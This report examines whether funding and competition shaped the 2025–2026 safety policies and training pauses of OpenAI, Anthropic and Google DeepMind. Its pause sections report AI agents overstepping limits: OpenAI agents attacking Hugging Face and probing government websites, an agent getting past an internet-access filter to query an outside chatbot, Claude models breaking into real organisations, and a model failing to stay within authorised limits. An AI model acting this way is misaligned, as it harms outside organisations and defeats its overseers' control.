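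The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices, using published documents and a questionnaire. In July 2025 Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. These grades measure how good a company's practices are by the panel's standards, so a company could keep every promise and still get a low grade for promising too little.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had much better access. To review part of Anthropic's August risk report, it saw the unredacted version, test scores for unreleased models and other internal data, and interviewed staff, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but METR thought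 Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold for automated research by then.

Anthropic had reported publicly that progress had sped up by "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated from the private figures that the factor was 1.97. The public report was consistent with that result, but readers couldn't tell from it how close Anthropic was to a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by then.

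Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's review and used that right heavily. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether its conclusions depended on the removed material.

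No published review yet covers Anthropic's compliance with the whole February policy. Anthropic has promised to commission one roughly every year, but these reviews will cover whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. OpenAI let outside assessors start work inside the company in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR, so some of the same people will be assessing both companies.

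### What the timing shows

| Date | Change | Company's explanation | What else was happening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind makes some safeguards depend on other developers | They do little unless everyone adopts them | DeepSeek had just released a cheap and capable model |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to respond to careless competitors | A competitor could change the risks | OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round two weeks earlier |
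| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | A minor revision | It was about to apply the standard |
| November 2025 | OpenAI's tax return omits safety | New words for the same goal | OpenAI had just finished restructuring |
| February 2026 | Anthropic limits its promise to pause but promises more reports | Stopping alone could make the world less safe | It had just raised $30 billion |
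| August to November 2026 | OpenAI tightens monitoring and lets in outside assessors | Its models had become more capable | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |

New knowledge of the risks is a good explanation for OpenAI's tighter rules of 2026, but not for the weaker rules, because no company justified those with evidence that its models were less dangerous than it had thought. Most of what Anthropic said it had learned by February 2026 concerned safeguards. It said the strictest ones would be harder to build than it had hoped and that nobody else was going to require them.

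Funding rounds come so often that a rule change near one proves little. If a company raised money every six months, two-thirds of all changes would fall within two months before or after a round by chance. The companies' own statements are better evidence that competition influenced the changes. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" when it explained the February change. All three developers also mention competitors in their rules.

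At OpenAI and Anthropic, pressure from investors can't be separated from pressure from competitors, because investors fund companies that keep up with their competitors, and keeping up takes that funding. Google DeepMind is the most useful comparison because it had no investors of its own to win over. Even so, two months before OpenAI added its clause about competitors, it made some of its safeguards depend on what other developers did. This is only one case, and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has shareholders too, but the case suggests that competition can weaken a safety rule even when a developer doesn't need to raise money.

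## Does financial security make it easier to slow down for safety?

Having enough money to afford a pause doesn't make an AI developer want one. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work for safety reasons, mostly after their own AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers or failed a test. OpenAI was losing far more money than Anthropic but paused just as readily.

### Why money might help

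On the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei wrote that the listing put the company in a stronger financial position, which "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to Hindustan Times.

Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10% (an invented figure) and the company released it six weeks late. At October's run rate of $81 billion, the delay would cost about $930 million in sales, equal to less than 1% of the $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic had at the end of September. A developer with $2 billion left might release the model on time and accept the risk.

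Anthropic's founders also have enough votes to refuse investors who want faster releases, and some investors may not push for them. After Amodei called for slower progress in September, Brad Gerstner, whose firm had co-led Anthropic's latest funding round, replied that the company would still go public because "The market knows how to price risk", according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. Hirsch, Muppidi and colleagues report in *Growth-slowdown dynamics* that several investors thought Anthropic could keep growing even if it slowed some development, because it earns most of its revenue from business customers.

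Customers may pay for caution too. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). This argument is convincing for some dangers. A bank won't give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent may ignore instructions, so research on making agents obey can pay for itself. But the bank gains little when Anthropic makes its models harder for a foreign spy to steal, or stops a stranger from using one to design a virus, so Anthropic needs another reason to fund that work.

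### Why it might not

Anthropic isn't keeping most of its money for emergencies. Amodei told investors in November that the ability to secure computing power was one of the main reasons for going public (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*). He described cash as a cushion in case Anthropic bought too much computing, but its obligations have grown along with its cash. Its purchase commitments rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*). Including leases, its total commitments grew from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion in the eight days before it filed these figures on 10 November (Observer, 2026, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*).

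To pay these bills, Anthropic has to keep replacing its models. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Open models are about four months behind the best closed ones on average, so a six-week delay uses up roughly a third of that lead. At Vercel, which routes developers' requests to different AI models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers will evidently pay more for Claude, but they can easily switch to cheaper models if it stops improving.

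Employees' wealth depends on the share price, so Anthropic can lose engineers if the price falls, even if the founders ignore shareholders. Six days after the first day of trading, the shares fell to $73.85, about a quarter below the first day's close, according to Profile.ru. But staff can also push for more caution. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought it and OpenAI were taking reckless risks.

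A developer that thinks its own success makes the world safer can also justify a long series of compromises. Anthropic has argued that to make AI safer, it must make AI more powerful, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, a Reuters article about the prospectus. Suppose a company believes that its survival lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points. It will accept a compromise if

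r < 2p,

where r is the risk that the compromise adds, in percentage points, and p is the increase in the company's chance of survival. If p is 0.1, the company will accept any compromise that adds less than 0.2 points. It could make 20 compromises that each add 0.15 points and find every one of them justified. Together they would add 3 points, which is more than the company's survival could ever be worth.

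Financial security should make it easier to slow down, because a rich company is likely to survive with or without the compromise. If p falls to 0.01, the company should refuse anything that adds more than 0.02 points. But Anthropic's leaders worry about falling behind as well as about going bankrupt. When the company limited its promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that commitments to act alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. A developer's savings don't protect it from being overtaken by competitors that also have money. If it counts losing its place at the frontier as a failure to survive, p stays high however rich it gets.

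### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI's pauses began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a wider pause in training, testing and running its most capable models with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal,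 reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

Anthropic had a similar problem. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it said it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises.

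Two of Anthropic's delays didn't follow an incident of this kind. It held back its Mythos model from February to June because of the model's hacking abilities. It also postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the postponement and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first.

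| What stopped | For how long | What prompted it | Likely cost | Did it resume? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for release | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and stronger hacking abilities | Later releases | Yes |
| OpenAI's work with tools on its most capable models | Open-ended, from September | Agents evading internet limits or probing government sites | Large if it lasted months | OpenAI set a condition (better safeguards) instead of a date |
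| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite; it was due in October | Failed internal tests | Lost sales and part of its lead | OpenAI shelved it |
| Anthropic's hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Claude models breaking into real organisations | Slower training and testing | Anthropic was still revising its environments in November |
| Anthropic's wider release of Mythos | About four months | The model's hacking abilities | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | Yes, in June |
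| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard for security and alignment | About a third of the average gap to open models | Planned for January |

The companies haven't published what these decisions cost. OpenAI's operating losses averaged about $1 billion a week in the third quarter. At that rate, it lost roughly $2 billion during the two-week pause, but it would have spent most of that money anyway and may have found other uses for the chips. The main cost of the pause came from its effect on later products.

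Shelving GPT-6.1 probably cost OpenAI more, since it had planned to release the model within weeks. In his review of Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best product available and would remain so at least until OpenAI released version 6.2. But OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold GPT-6.1 back, because it was trying to win business customers, and few of them would want an agent that exceeds its authority.

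Anthropic's delay to pretraining may have cost less than it seems. The company told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Anthropic could use chips that aren't training a new model to serve some of those customers, or to replace part of the expensive short-term capacity it has been buying. It also continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

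Moving staff may have been a bigger sacrifice, because people who are protecting the next model from theft can't also be improving its abilities. In recent months Anthropic had reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

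Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reasonably objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 ten days before the IPO. But the article also notes that Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it would delay pretraining "for more than a month". Anthropic could face lawsuits if that was false, so it probably did postpone something, though outsiders can't check how much.

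Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay in his essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution, because they could have read about the delay a month earlier, and funds that track MSCI's share indexes had to buy Anthropic's shares that day. Some investors seem to have been more interested in Amodei's statement, in the same essay, that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, since shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

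### OpenAI's reasons for waiting to list

On 11 September, Sam Altman told Fortune that concerns about AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". He said OpenAI first had to deal with what safety and alignment would require and how the industry and governments could work together (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Coxon had resigned from Anthropic a few days earlier.

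Safety may have been only part of the reason. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before 2027. Garfinkle wonders whether it is easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than about present concerns. In OpenAI's favour, Estrada (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that the company had long said it was in no hurry, although it had confidentially filed for an IPO in June.

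Postponing an IPO doesn't by itself slow AI development, because OpenAI can train models just as fast while it is private. The delay gave Altman time to rewrite OpenAI's safety rules while there was no public share price to fall. But it also left OpenAI dependent on a private funding round that investors were cutting back, so the company gave up some of the financial security that may make caution easier.

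### Amodei's pledge and the prospectus

On listing day, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Neither commitment is conditional on what competitors do.

Anthropic was more guarded in its prospectus, warning investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that didn't adopt similar limits. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. His reading is a little too strict, because Anthropic disclosed in the same filing that it was delaying pretraining, which it did alone. Its safety framework does support his reading for longer delays, since Anthropic promises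 to delay in only two situations, and both depend on its competitors.

The pledge and the prospectus are compatible if Anthropic is willing to delay briefly on its own but for longer only if others do too. Amodei's comparison on CNBC that day suggests something like this. He said AI progress was like being able to drive at 200 miles an hour after driving at 60, and that Anthropic might choose to "only drive at 90", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). That would be less than half the possible speed but 50% faster than before.

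The pledge also leaves Anthropic to decide when it is confident enough. Amodei has written that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks reducing the risk that far would probably also require an international agreement. If he is right, no single company could wait "as long as is necessary".

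### A year at half the revenue

A simple stress test of Anthropic's finances assumes that revenue immediately falls to half its third-quarter pace and stays there for a year.

| | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue at half the third-quarter pace | 33.9 |
| Commitments due in the year to September 2027 (10 November filing) | 70.7 |
| **Gap** | **36.8** |
| Cash and short-term investments, end of September 2026 | 131.9 |
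| Anthropic's proceeds from the IPO, before fees | 79.4 |
| Private share sale | 26.0 |
| **Money available** | **237.3** |

Anthropic could cover the gap more than six times over. The underwriters' purchase of extra shares added about $12 billion more. The company could therefore survive a much worse year than a delay of a few months would probably cause, since most customers would keep using the existing models until a better one was available.

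The test includes only the commitments as costs. Anthropic's other costs, excluding donation charges, ran at an annual rate of about $23 billion in the third quarter. If they stayed at that rate, the shortfall would be about $59 billion, and Anthropic would end the year with roughly $178 billion.

The bills then grow, with existing commitments averaging about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at half its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would lose about $105 billion a year and run out of money around the middle of 2029. Its savings could pay for one very bad year and part of the recovery. They could pay for the many years of slower development that Lifland wants only if revenue held up or suppliers agreed to wait.

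Halved revenue would also mean many customers had left, and some might never return. Borrowing would become harder too. Anthropic's bonds are already rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to Mowshowitz. Google and Amazon are its shareholders, suppliers and resellers, so a slump in AI could hurt all three companies at once. According to TechCentral.ie, the International Monetary Fund calls the danger from such ties a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and revenue that never arrives.

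OpenAI has less financial room to slow down. It expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, and losing half its revenue for a year, measured at the third-quarter rate, would add about $20 billion. At that rate, its savings of just over $100 billion would last about a year and a half.

### What money permits and what starts a pause

The money from Anthropic's listing can't have caused any of the pauses in the table, because Anthropic and OpenAI decided on all of them before it arrived. The pauses show that a company can stop work while losing more than $13 billion a quarter. But both companies had over $100 billion at the end of September, so it's unclear from these cases what a developer close to bankruptcy would have done.

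Anthropic, the more financially secure of the two companies, made the clearest precautionary choices when it held back Mythos and delayed pretraining. That fits the idea that financial security helps. But the companies' leaders also have different beliefs about the risks, and two companies are too few to separate the effect of those beliefs from the effect of finances. OpenAI was also being precautionary when it shelved GPT-6.1 in response to a test, before the public could use the model.

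On its own, Anthropic is trying out a rule under which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait about 60 to 90 days after a large advance. If a 60-day wait delayed Anthropic's next model by the same amount, it would cost about $1.3 billion on the invented figures used earlier, which Anthropic could easily pay. Money couldn't restore its position if competitors overtook it during those 60 days, but a law would make American competitors wait too.

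Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could make AI's risks worse. In the sequel, published 11 days after the listing, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. That will be the company's first decision about extending the delay since it raised money from the listing.
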